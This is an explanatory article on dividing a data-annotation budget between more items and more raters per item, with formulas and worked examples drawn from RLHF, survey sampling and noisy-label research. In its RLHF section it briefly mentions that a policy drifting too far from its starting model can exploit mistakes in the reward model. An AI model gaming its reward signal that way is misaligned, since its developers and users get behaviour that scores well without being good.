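# Spending an annotation budget on more comparisons or on more raters per comparison

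## The allocation problem and its terms

Developers of AI systems pay people to judge, for instance, whether a photograph contains a person or which of two chatbot answers is better. They use these judgements to train and evaluate models. Each project has a limited annotation budget, so developers have to decide how to divide it between judging more examples and collecting more judgements of each example.

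Suppose a project can pay for 30,000 judgements of chatbot answers. It can show 30,000 different pairs of answers to one person each, or 10,000 pairs to three people each. The first option covers three times as many pairs, but no second rater can correct a careless judgement. The second lets two raters outvote one who makes a mistake, but it leaves the other 20,000 pairs unjudged.

An *item* is the thing being judged. In preference data, each item is a *comparison*, in which someone chooses between two model responses to the same prompt. A *rater* is whoever judges the item, usually a person and sometimes an AI model. A *vote* is one rater's judgement on one item, and the budget is measured in votes. N is the number of different items and K is the number of raters per item, so the project buys N × K votes, here 30,000 × 1 or 10,000 × 3. If K is more than one, the project can reduce the votes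 on each item to a *majority vote*, the answer most raters gave, or keep the *vote distribution*, the share of raters who gave each answer. Two votes for A and one for B become "A" by majority vote and "67% A" as a distribution.

### What an item costs

The same number of votes can cost different amounts, because each new item must be obtained before anyone can vote on it. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, separate the cost of obtaining an unlabelled example, C_U (the *item cost*), from the cost of a label, C_L. A vote on a new item costs C_U + C_L, while another vote on an old item costs only C_L. In one of their cases, a classifier decides whether two web pages describe the same product. Extracting the product details from the pages is slow manual work, but a non-expert's opinion on whether the products match is cheap.

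If each comparison costs 50 cents plus $1 per vote, then 30,000 comparisons with one vote each cost $45,000, and 10,000 comparisons with three votes each cost $35,000. The $10,000 difference would pay for about 2,850 more comparisons with three votes each.

The item cost of a chatbot comparison is not always negligible, even though a model writes both responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people like answers that draw on a chatbot's memories of them. Each participant first built a profile from their own ChatGPT history. The researchers then prepared response pairs for 100 of that person's past queries and kept the 15 with the clearest differences. Only the participant could judge those pairs, so K could not rise above one however much money was left.

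The age of a comparison also matters. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers prefer comparisons between responses from the current family of models, because different models write differently. An extra vote on an old comparison may therefore concern responses that the current model would no longer give.

Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data costs $1 or more as of 2026, and that AI feedback costs less than a cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimated 10 to 70 cents for each pair its raters annotated. If AI feedback costs less than a cent, generating two responses may well cost more than having an AI rater judge them.

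### From a comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many chatbots. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions change. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

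Raters typically see the two responses side by side and mark a scale, such as a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Some early projects used eight points, which leaves no midpoint for a tie. Training often keeps only which response won and may discard ties. In MultiPref, a dataset with four votes on each comparison, about 26% of votes were ties, and *ResponseRank* (2025) ignored them in its experiments. It also drew only one of the four votes per comparison for training, to imitate typical practice.

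Other projects collect several votes per comparison. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged each comparison independently. The researchers kept the three votes that agreed most and discarded the comparison if even those were far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something.

Developers then use the votes in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First they train a language model to follow instructions. Next they use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, usually a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single score for a response to a prompt. Finally they train the *policy*, the model whose behaviour they want to shape. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the version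 that Liu and colleagues set out, the policy maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as, because a policy that drifts too far can exploit mistakes in the reward model. Raters never see most of these responses, so the reward model has to generalise from their votes to new prompts and responses.

To turn choices into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

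P(A beats B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The utility u is how much a person values a response, and β sets how consistent the person's choices are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives each person their own utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone values A at 0.7 and B at 0.5, and β = 5, then β times the gap of 0.2 is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, this person picks A about 73% of the time. That falls to 55% with β = 1 and rises to 98% with β = 20. For a given β, the probability depends only on the gap, so utilities of 0.4 and 0.2 also give 73% with β = 5. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether both responses were good or both were poor.

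A reward model has no separate β because β is already included in its scores. For each vote, training computes a loss of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score, and adjusts the model to lower the total loss. If A currently scores 1 point above B, a vote for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a vote for B adds 1.31.

N and K both affect training through the loss. Suppose two of three raters prefer A. If the developers keep all three votes, the combined loss is lowest when A leads by ln 2, about 0.69 points, which corresponds to a 67% chance of choosing A. If they keep only the majority vote, the loss continues to fall however large A's lead becomes. The same is true when K is one. In those cases, the other comparisons used to train the model and any limits the developers put on training keep the lead from growing indefinitely.

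### Noise and disagreement

That dissenting vote for B could have come about in two quite different ways.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, define label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's true internal judgement. *Noise* is variation that a rater would not stand by, as when a tired radiologist overlooks a tumour on a scan but would correct the report on a second look. *Disagreement* means stable differences between raters' judgements of the same item. If one person finds a joke funny and another doesn't, and each would give the same verdict next week, there is no error for a third opinion to correct.

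Some tasks fit either description. A platform with detailed rules may treat a post as either "dehumanizing" or not, and take disagreement among raters only as a sign that the case is hard. Resnick and colleagues point out that another platform could reasonably call a post somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of raters consider it dehumanizing, and very dehumanizing if 90% do.

Adding raters does not show whether an evenly split vote comes from indifference or firm disagreement. If a thousand people vote once each, about 500 votes will go to each side whether everyone picks at random or half the population firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B. If the same people vote again, those who pick at random will match their first answer about half the time, while those with firm views will match it every time. A further vote by the same rater on the same comparison is called a *repeat*, and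 it gives information about that comparison that no number of first-time votes can supply.

Real raters fall between those extremes. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 text items in each of four tasks and relabel them two weeks later. The workers agreed with one another 66.7% of the time and with themselves only 74.2%. The researchers had picked items that earlier raters had disagreed on, so both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary material. In the memory study, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and chose the same side in 68% of them.

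Abercrombie and colleagues proposed interpreting the two kinds of agreement together. If raters are consistent with themselves but not with each other, the item is probably subjective. If they are consistent with neither, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters did poor work. Their own test did not support this proposal. Experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories had no significant relation to either kind of agreement. The test was weak, however, because the experts found it hard to agree on the categories.

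Raters can also differ in how they interpret the criterion, which repeat judgments by the same rater don't reveal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes raters who understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each can be perfectly consistent, so their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, though clearer instructions might remove it.

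AI raters are noisy as well. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges changed their verdict on an identical pair of responses in about 14% of re-runs. The rate varied widely by question. On many of the 29 questions the verdict never changed, while on others it was close to a coin flip. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI preference data has low noise and high bias, and human data the reverse. Asking the same AI model again reveals its noise but not its bias, since a biased judge can give the same biased answer every time.

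### Who casts the votes

N and K leave out how many people take part. Here are some ways to lay out the same 30,000 votes.

| Items (N) | Raters per item (K) | Votes per rater on an item | People in all | Votes per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 1 | 30,000 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 1 | 30,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 1,500 |
| 15,000 | 1 | 2 (one repeat) | 20 | 1,500 |

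Actual datasets differ just as widely. Fewer than 20 trained annotators supplied the human votes for Skywork-Reward-V2 over about nine months. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) came from 3,603 people in five countries, who were asked for their individual opinions and completed a median of 67 comparisons each. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes two datasets with rater pools between these in size: MultiPref, with 189 raters averaging 225 examples each, and HelpSteer2, with roughly 1,000 raters averaging 75.

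The number of raters matters because votes from the same rater resemble each other. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) separates the resulting error into a part from variation within each rater and a part from differences between raters. More votes per rater reduce the within-rater part, but only more raters can reduce the between-rater part.

A hypothetical project collects 30,000 votes, split evenly among M raters, to estimate how often people prefer the longer of two responses. The true average is 50%, and individuals' own rates vary around it with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Ignoring differences between comparisons, the variance of the estimate is 0.04/M + 0.21/30,000. The standard error is about 4.5 percentage points with 20 raters and about 0.45 points with 3,000.

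With a small pool of, say, 20 raters, a project can train everyone properly. It can also learn a lot about a rater's reliability and tastes from 1,500 votes, but almost nothing from one. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a platform may collect many comparisons and still find it hard to get several from any one user.

Tracking which rater gave each vote can change the best choice of K. In simulations from *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best K for one test on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, was 40 when the analysis ignored raters' behaviour across items and 100 when it included that behaviour.

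### What the votes are for

The right division of a budget also depends on what the project will do with the votes, and there are four main goals.

One purpose of collecting labels is to train a classifier, the case Sheng and colleagues studied. Success then means accuracy on new examples, which they measured against true labels. A wrong training label does harm only if it makes the classifier less accurate.

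Another goal is to find out which of two models is better. Verdicts on individual items can be wrong as long as the overall order of the models is right and would be the same if someone repeated the study. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) frames the budget question as a choice between rating n documents once and rating n/2 documents twice.

The goal may instead be to predict how opinions are distributed. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) considers the case where a budget covers only some of a panel's votes and the forecaster has to predict the rest. Taking a majority vote would discard the vote distribution that the forecaster is trying to predict.

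The remaining goal is to shape a policy's behaviour for people who want different things. Gölz and colleagues judge a policy by *average utility*, the mean over people of how much each values a response. A response with higher average utility can still lose a majority vote. Suppose 60 people in 100 value response A at 0.55 and response B at 0.50, while the other 40 value A at 0.2 and B at 0.9. If everyone votes for the response they value more, A wins 60 to 40, but its average utility is only 0.41, compared with 0.66 for B. Switching from A to B would lose each of the 60 only 0.05 and gain each of the 40 0.7, but the vote gives everyone's preference the same weight, however strong it is.

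## How extra votes and extra items reduce error

Extra votes on an item make its verdict more reliable, so a project that needs correct verdicts may want several votes per item. A project that needs only an average over items usually does best with one vote per item, because extra items make the average more reliable. With more items, the average depends less on which ones the project picked.

### Majority votes on a single item

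Suppose an item has a right answer and each rater finds it with probability q, independently of the others. With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right (probability q³) or if exactly two are (probability 3q²(1 − q)). For q = 0.7 these come to 0.343 and 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. For any odd K,

P(majority right) = Σ C(K, j) q^j (1 − q)^(K − j), summed over j from (K + 1)/2 to K,

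where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the K raters are right.

| Accuracy of one rater (q) | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

*Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010), an extended version of the paper by Sheng and colleagues, uses this formula to show that a few extra votes help most when raters are moderately accurate. At q = 0.9, going from three raters to 11 improves accuracy only slightly. Below q = 0.5, extra votes make the majority less accurate.

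The returns also diminish as K grows. At q = 0.7, the second and third votes together add 8.4 percentage points of accuracy, the fourth and fifth add 5.3, and the sixth and seventh add 3.7. Two new votes can change the verdict only if one answer led by a single vote and both new votes go to the other. Such narrow leads become rarer as votes accumulate. If the project breaks ties at random, a second vote on its own leaves accuracy at q.

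With 30,000 votes and q = 0.7, a project can collect one vote on each of 30,000 items and get about 21,000 correct verdicts, or three votes on each of 10,000 items and get about 7,840. Using three votes per item lowers the share of wrong verdicts from 30% to 22%, but yields over 13,000 fewer correct verdicts.

Raters usually differ in accuracy, and a majority vote can be less accurate than the best rater. Ipeirotis and colleagues work out the case of three raters with accuracies p − d, p and p + d. If the three are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time, their majority is right 78.5% of the time, more often than any of them alone. If they are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, the majority is right 80% of the time, so the project would get better labels from the best rater alone, provided it knows who that is.

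### Items that most raters get wrong

The table assumes that every item is equally hard. Suppose instead that raters are right 90% of the time on half the items and 50% of the time on the other half. A single vote is still right 70% of the time on average, but three votes give 73.6% instead of 78.4%, and five give 74.6% instead of 83.7%. Accuracy cannot pass 75% however many people vote. Extra votes help little on the easy items, where raters are already usually right, and not at all on the hard ones, where they are guessing.

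Extra votes make the majority less accurate, and increase confidence in the wrong answer, when most raters make the same mistake, perhaps because the instructions are misleading or a photograph contains an optical illusion. If only 10% of raters get an item right, one vote is right 10% of the time, a majority of three 2.8% and a majority of five 0.9%. This happens even when raters vote independently, without copying each other, because most people in the population they are drawn from get the item wrong.

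In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) model each item with its own error rate. They prove that raising the number of votes per item, K, from one odd number to the next reduces errors only if that rate is at most one half. They also studied over 200,000 image-labelling tasks, each answered several times by workers on a professional platform. Ambiguous images, differences between workers and fatigue during a shift all predicted disagreement with the majority. But they treated the majority answer as correct, so an image that nearly everyone misread would have looked easy.

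### Telling a close split from an even one

Many comparisons of chatbot answers may have no right answer, and a project might want to know what share of people prefer answer A. If that share is p, an estimate from K votes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*).

To tell a 55–45 split from an even one, the interval around 55% has to stop short of 50%, so 1.96 standard errors must be no more than 0.05. This requires

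K = 1.96² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.05² ≈ 380.

By the same calculation, a 60–40 split needs about 92 votes and a 70–30 split needs about 20. Halving the distance from an even split roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

With 380 votes, the project would still miss a true share of 55% about half the time, because the share in the sample would often fall below 55% and the interval would then usually include 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the project needs about 780 votes.

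A budget of 30,000 votes covers fewer than 80 comparisons at 380 votes each. Three or five raters per comparison are too few to measure a close split. On a 55–45 comparison, the majority of three raters picks the more popular response only 57% of the time, and the majority of five does so 59% of the time.

### Averages over many items

The goal of a project may be to estimate how often people prefer one model's answers to another's across all the prompts that users might write. Each comparison has its own share of people who prefer the first model, and the goal is to estimate the average of those shares. Many projects don't need to know the share for any particular comparison.

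The error in this average has two parts. The shares differ from one comparison to the next, with variance σ²_between, so the result depends on which comparisons the project drew. Votes on the same comparison also differ from each other, with average variance σ²_within. This includes both noise and disagreement. If K different raters vote on each of N comparisons, the variance of the estimated average is

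σ²_between/N + σ²_within/(NK).

Raising the number of items, N, shrinks both parts of the error, while raising the number of votes per item, K, shrinks only the second. If every vote costs the same and items are free, the budget fixes NK and therefore the second part. The first part is smallest when N is as large as possible, which means K = 1. A lemma in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) gives the same result for estimating a model's average quality. A second judgement of the same item adds less information than a judgement of a new item because the first two share that item's difficulty.

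Miller works through a similar case in which a model answers each exam question K times, and the same algebra applies to votes. If the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ²_between is 1/12 and σ²_within is 1/6. Raising K from one to two then cuts the variance by a third, and raising it to four cuts it by half. No value of K can cut it by more than two thirds. Spending the extra votes on new items instead would cut the variance by half with twice as many votes and by three quarters with four times as many.

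Survey statisticians met this problem long before AI developers did, because interviewing several patients in each of a few hospitals is cheaper than travelling to a different hospital for each patient. Snijders (2001), in *Sampling*, expresses the loss of precision as a *design effect*, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of people interviewed per hospital and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between hospitals. For votes on items, n becomes K, the number of votes per item. In Miller's example ρ is one third, so three votes per item give a design effect of 1.67, and 30,000 votes on 10,000 items give only as much precision as 18,000 votes on separate items.

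Experimental results match the algebra. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* used three datasets of emotions in conversation to test how well a forecaster could predict a panel's votes. The first additional vote on an item improved the predictions roughly three times as much as the second. Spreading a fixed budget evenly over the items beat concentrating it on fewer of them at all 15 budget levels tested, and the difference was significant at 14 of those levels.

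Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated AI models' accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used new questions first. The pool held only 200 questions. Once they ran out, Messing's plan varied their wording, which eventually halved the error compared with a strategy that only added questions and so had to stop at 200.

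All this assumes that the items are a sample from a larger population. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. If a project cares only about a fixed list of items and has votes on all of them, σ²_between contributes no error, and more votes on those items reduce the error that remains. If the items are a sample, extra votes cannot make up for having too few items. In Miller's example, 100 items leave a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points even if a million people vote on each. Psychologists face the same problem when participants respond to a small set of pictures or words. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that the chance of detecting an effect then typically levels off below 100%, however many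 participants take part.

### When items cost money

Let c₁ be the item cost and c₂ the cost of a vote. N items with K votes each cost N(c₁ + c₂K). Multiplying the variance by this total cost removes N and leaves

(σ²_between + σ²_within/K)(c₁ + c₂K).

Only two of the terms in this product depend on K. One is σ²_between c₂K, which grows with K, and the other is σ²_within c₁/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of votes per item is

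K = √(c₁σ²_within / (c₂σ²_between)).

The project rounds the result to a whole number and uses one vote if it is below one. Snijders gives the same formula for people within hospitals or other groups and credits it to Cochran's 1977 textbook on sampling. The formula does not depend on the size of the budget, so a project with ten times the money should buy ten times as many items, with the same number of votes on each.

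The table applies the formula to a $30,000 budget with votes at $1 each, using Miller's variances. The cheap items cost 5 cents each, perhaps for generating two responses to an existing prompt. The costly items are prompts that an expert writes for $50 each.

| Votes per item (K) | Cheap items: N | Standard error (points) | Costly items: N | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,571 | 0.30 | 588 | 2.06 |
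| 3 | 9,836 | 0.38 | 566 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 2,985 | 0.58 | 500 | 1.41 |
| 30 | 998 | 0.94 | 375 | 1.54 |

The formula gives 0.3 for the cheap items, so one vote each is best. It gives 10 for the costly items. Collecting ten votes per prompt instead of one means giving up only 88 of the 588 expert prompts, and it cuts the standard error by almost a third. Getting the same precision with one vote per prompt would take 1,250 prompts and cost $63,750.

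A project doesn't need to use the exact best K. With the costly items, any K from five to 20 votes keeps the standard error below 1.5 points. The error is much larger with only one vote per costly item or with 30 votes per cheap item.

The ratio of the variances matters as much as the ratio of the costs, and it differs greatly between tasks. Wang (2025) measured both variances in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* for differences in score between pairs of AI models, where the variance within a question comes from a model giving different answers on different attempts. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on a coding benchmark, the within-question standard error was about six times the between-question one, so the variances differed by a factor of about 36. If a new item cost as much as a vote, the best K would be six with that ratio and 1.4 with Miller's ratio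 of two.

A project with only one vote per item cannot estimate this ratio from its data, because it cannot separate variation between votes on the same item from variation between items. It needs a pilot in which at least some items get two or more votes.

### The floor set by a small pool of raters

The formulas so far treat each vote as if it came from a fresh person, but in practice the same raters usually vote on many items. Let σ²_rater be the variance of raters' personal tendencies, such as a liking for long answers, across the population of possible raters. If R distinct raters share the votes equally, the variance of the average becomes

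σ²_between/N + σ²_within/(NK) + σ²_rater/R,

where σ²_within now leaves out the differences between raters that the last term counts. Neither N nor K appears in that term. If the 20 people in the pool happen to like long answers more than most people do, asking them about more comparisons only measures their liking more precisely.

In the earlier example of 20 raters and longer responses, going from 30,000 votes to an unlimited number would lower the standard error only from 4.48 to 4.47 percentage points.

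Even small differences between raters matter if each rater casts many votes. Survey researchers see the same problem with interviewers, who influence the answers they collect. The formula for the design effect is the same as before, with n now the number of interviews per interviewer. *The anchoring method* gives 35 interviews per interviewer and a correlation of 0.03 as typical, which doubles the variance. With the same correlation and 1,500 votes per rater, the design effect would be 46, and 30,000 votes would be worth about 650 independent ones. In *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*, Zins and Burgard warn that survey planners who confuse interviewer effects with the effects of the sampling design may pay for more respondents when they need more interviewers.

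It is easy to conclude from this that each item needs more votes, but R and K are different numbers. An example from generalizability theory, the branch of educational measurement that divides the error in test scores by source, helps to separate them. Sanders (1991), in *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory*, considers an exam with n₁ essay questions in which each of n₂ raters marks every answer. The error variance in students' scores is

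3.421/n₁ + 1.140/n₂ + 11.850/(n₁n₂).

Each question costs $40, and paying one rater to mark all the students' answers to it costs $80. If the same raters mark every question, the best plan for $3,000 is eight questions and four raters, which gives an error variance of 1.08. Using 25 questions and one rater gives 1.75, mostly because the variance of 1.140 from that rater's particular view of the students isn't averaged over several raters. If 25 different raters marked one question each, the same variances would give an error variance of about 0.66. Each answer would still need only one mark, so the exam could have used this plan as long as recruiting the extra raters cost little.

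Studies of AI judges usually have every judge score every item, so R and K rise together. In one of Messing's tests, three AI judges assessed whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and Messing concluded that adding judges would help more than adding items. At a fixed budget, though, trading some items for a wider range of judges reduced the standard error by only 9%.

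*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgements by nine AI judges to measure how reliably they could tell AI systems apart. Some judges favour particular systems, and adding items cannot average out that bias. When judges scored answers one at a time using the instructions of MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, two judges with 30 items were as reliable as one judge with 77. One judge could not reach a slightly higher reliability target with any number of items.

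This limit depends on the judges and their task. With a common 0–5 scale, excluding three judges that nobody would be likely to choose today let a single judge reach the usual standard of reliability on three of four sets of items. When the judges compared two answers instead of scoring them separately, the differences between judges almost vanished and one judge was enough. This is encouraging for preference data, but AI models' preferences may be more alike than people's. The comparisons were also biased by order, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

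Ignoring differences between raters also makes results look more certain than they are. The usual confidence interval narrows as items are added, but the error from the raters stays the same size, so the interval misses the true value more and more often. Messing found this in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of AI answers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* found in simulations that allowing for raters' behaviour increases the required budget.

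The error floor σ²_rater/R matters only if the raters represent a wider population. If a company defines a policy violation by the judgement of its 20 trained reviewers, their shared tendencies are part of the standard, so σ²_rater/R is not an error.

If a project does want to represent a wider population, the formula for the best K also gives the best number of votes per rater. The cost of recruiting a rater replaces the item cost, and σ²_rater replaces σ²_between. If recruiting and training each rater costs $50, a vote costs $1, and the variances are those of the long-answer example (0.04 between raters and 0.21 within them), the best number is √(50 × 0.21 / 0.04), or about 16 votes. A budget of $30,000 then pays for 454 raters casting 16 votes each, with a standard error of 1.1 points. With only 20 raters, the same budget would pay for 29,000 votes, four times as many, but the standard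 error would be 4.5 points.

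## Training a classifier on single or repeated labels

The first experiments to compare single and repeated labels for training classifiers, in 2008, found that adding labels to old items could improve accuracy on unseen data more than adding the same number of labels to new items. Later experiments mostly favoured one label per item. Much of the difference probably comes from the learning algorithms the researchers used.

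In this literature, "repeated labels" are votes by different raters on the same item, not repeats by the same rater.

### The first experiments

Sheng and colleagues used 12 two-class datasets of 958 to 8,598 examples. They held back 30% of the examples for testing and hid the labels of the rest. Each time an experiment requested a label, a simulated rater gave the correct one with probability p, which was 0.6 or 0.8 in the main experiments. The researchers trained classifiers with J48, a program that builds decision trees. A decision tree predicts an example's class through a branching series of questions about its features. They tested the trees against the true labels and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

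They began with learning curves, which plot a classifier's accuracy against the number of training examples. On a dataset about mushrooms, a classifier trained on perfect labels made no errors after a few hundred examples. Less accurate labels produced lower curves, and the classifier learned nothing from labels that were right only half the time. A project can move along its current curve by buying new items, or move to a higher curve by buying better labels. Buying new items is the better choice while the curve is steep, but buying better labels can be the better choice once it has flattened.

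Two runs on the mushroom data, both with free unlabeled examples, show that either strategy can be better. One run started with 100 examples, each with one vote at p = 0.6. Adding votes to those examples improved the tree more than spending the votes on new examples. The other run started with 50 examples at p = 0.8, and there new examples improved the tree more. Extra votes soon made the 50 labels almost perfect, after which the tree could not improve because 50 examples were too few. The other datasets gave similar results.

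In the 2010 version, Ipeirotis and colleagues reran the experiments on eight of the datasets with 50 random splits. They changed the measure of success to the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The repeated-label strategy now also acquired new items and collected ten votes on each. On the mushroom data with p = 0.6, it beat single labels at the same total cost, even though items were free. The tree did better with a tenth as many examples, although ten votes raise label accuracy only from 60% to about 73%.

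All these raters were simulated. They were equally accurate, made independent mistakes and were as likely to mislabel one item as any other. Sheng and colleagues expected real raters to differ in accuracy and to make correlated mistakes.

### Why a classifier can do without repeated votes

A classifier can average out labeling mistakes without a second label on any item, because it learns from many similar items. *Effect of Label Redundancy in Crowdsourcing for Training Machine Learning Models* (Shimizu and Wakabayashi, 2022) describes training as a majority vote over similar examples.

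Suppose raters are right 70% of the time, and a classifier treats a group of similar photographs alike. All the photographs in the group have the same right answer. If 15 photographs get one vote each, the most common label in the group is right 95% of the time. The result is the same if five photographs get three votes each and the project trains on all 15 votes. If the project first reduces each photograph's votes to a majority, accuracy falls to 93%, because a 2–1 result then counts as much as a unanimous one. Collecting extra votes per photograph therefore doesn't improve accuracy here, and the classifier sees ten fewer photographs.

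This kind of pooling can work with very poor labels. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports training neural networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About ten of those 100 labels are right by chance, so the right digit gets about 11 of the 101 labels, while each wrong digit gets about ten. The networks still reached over 90% accuracy, though they needed considerably more data.

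Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. With enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if fewer than half the labels are wrong in a two-class task, or fewer than 90% in a ten-class task. The proof assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong classes. For other kinds of noise, they conjecture that methods that use the noisy data will do better than methods that ignore it.

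Pooling single labels across similar posts can fail when raters make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose that 60 in every 100 posts that look alike to a classifier are hateful, and that raters miss 30% of hateful posts but never flag a harmless one. With one vote per post, only 42 in 100 are labeled "hateful", so the classifier learns to call the whole group harmless, and more posts will not change that. Majority votes of three raise the number to 47, and majority votes of five raise it to just over 50, which is enough to change the prediction to "hateful". These figures assume that raters miss posts independently. If nearly all raters miss the same posts, extra votes don't help either.

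Labelling more examples also doesn't offset rater errors if the classifier doesn't pool labels across examples. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example cannot be more than 70% accurate when raters are right 70% of the time, however many singly labelled examples it has. Taking the majority of three votes per example raises that limit to 78%.

### Flexible learners, rater accuracy and budget

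Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, asked when this failure matters in practice. More flexible learners have a greater need for clean labels. In one of their examples, a learner must work out who counts as a senior citizen from people's ages and some noisy labels, when the true rule is "over 65". A learner that can only choose one cut-off age will probably land near 65 despite many wrong labels, but one that can split the ages into any number of ranges may give a wrongly labelled 40-year-old a separate range.

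They tested this on artificial data with two classes, 50 features per example and a budget of 500 votes from raters who were right 75% of the time. For repeated labels, up to three, five or seven raters voted on each item, and voting stopped as soon as one answer had enough votes to win, so "up to three" used about 2.4 votes per item on average. Logistic regression and support vector machines did best with single labels. Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are more flexible, did better with repeated labels, and deeper trees gained more than shallow ones. As the number of features rose, logistic regression also began to do better with repeated labels, since every feature gives it another way to fit the noise.

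Lin and colleagues found that repeated labels helped most when raters were moderately accurate, not when they were least accurate. Moderately accurate raters' labels also improve the most from a majority vote. With decision trees, strategies of up to five or seven votes helped most when raters were 65% accurate, and the strategy of up to three votes helped most somewhere between 65% and 75%.

Single labels eventually worked better than repeated labels as the budget grew. With 75% accurate raters and trees at most ten levels deep, repeated labels worked better until the budget reached about 60,000 votes. With 55% accurate raters, the switch came at about 4,000 votes. A tree of limited depth can sort examples into only so many groups, so a larger budget puts more examples in each group, and the mistakes within a group cancel out.

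Lin and colleagues then trained logistic regression on 12 real datasets with simulated raters. When raters were 55% accurate, repeated labels gave better results than single labels on the five datasets with 100 or more features and worse results on the other seven. Repeated labels did better at 75% accuracy, but single labels were still better on some datasets. Decision trees nearly always did better with repeated labels on this data, but they were less accurate than logistic regression. A project whose decision tree needs repeated labels might gain more from switching to a simpler learner than from buying extra labels. The 2008 experiments also used decision trees, which may be why they favoured repeated labels.

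### Neural networks and fine-tuned language models

Most experiments have found that large neural networks don't need repeated labels, although these results might suggest otherwise because such networks are flexible enough to memorise their training data.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, supplied a theoretical threshold. Their training method estimates each rater's reliability even from single labels, by comparing the labels with the classifier's own predictions. For a two-class task and a fixed number of votes, their limit on the classifier's extra error is proportional to

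√K / (1 − 2β),

where β is the average weight that the method gives to the wrong answer after K votes on an item. Raising K increases the numerator, because the project can afford fewer items, but it also lowers β. When raters are 70% accurate, the formula gives about 6.3 for one vote per item and 4.7 for three, so three votes are better. At 90% it gives 1.6 and 1.9, so one vote is better. The switch comes at about 82.5%.

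This is a worst-case limit, and single labels did better in the experiments than it suggests. Khetan and colleagues used a fixed total of 35,000 real votes on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and varied the number of votes per image from one to seven. One vote per image gave the best classifier. Single labels also gave the best classifier on a ten-class image task where only a fifth of the simulated raters knew the answers and the rest guessed. A more conventional method, which needs overlapping votes to tell good raters from bad, improved on that task as the number of votes per image rose from one to five.

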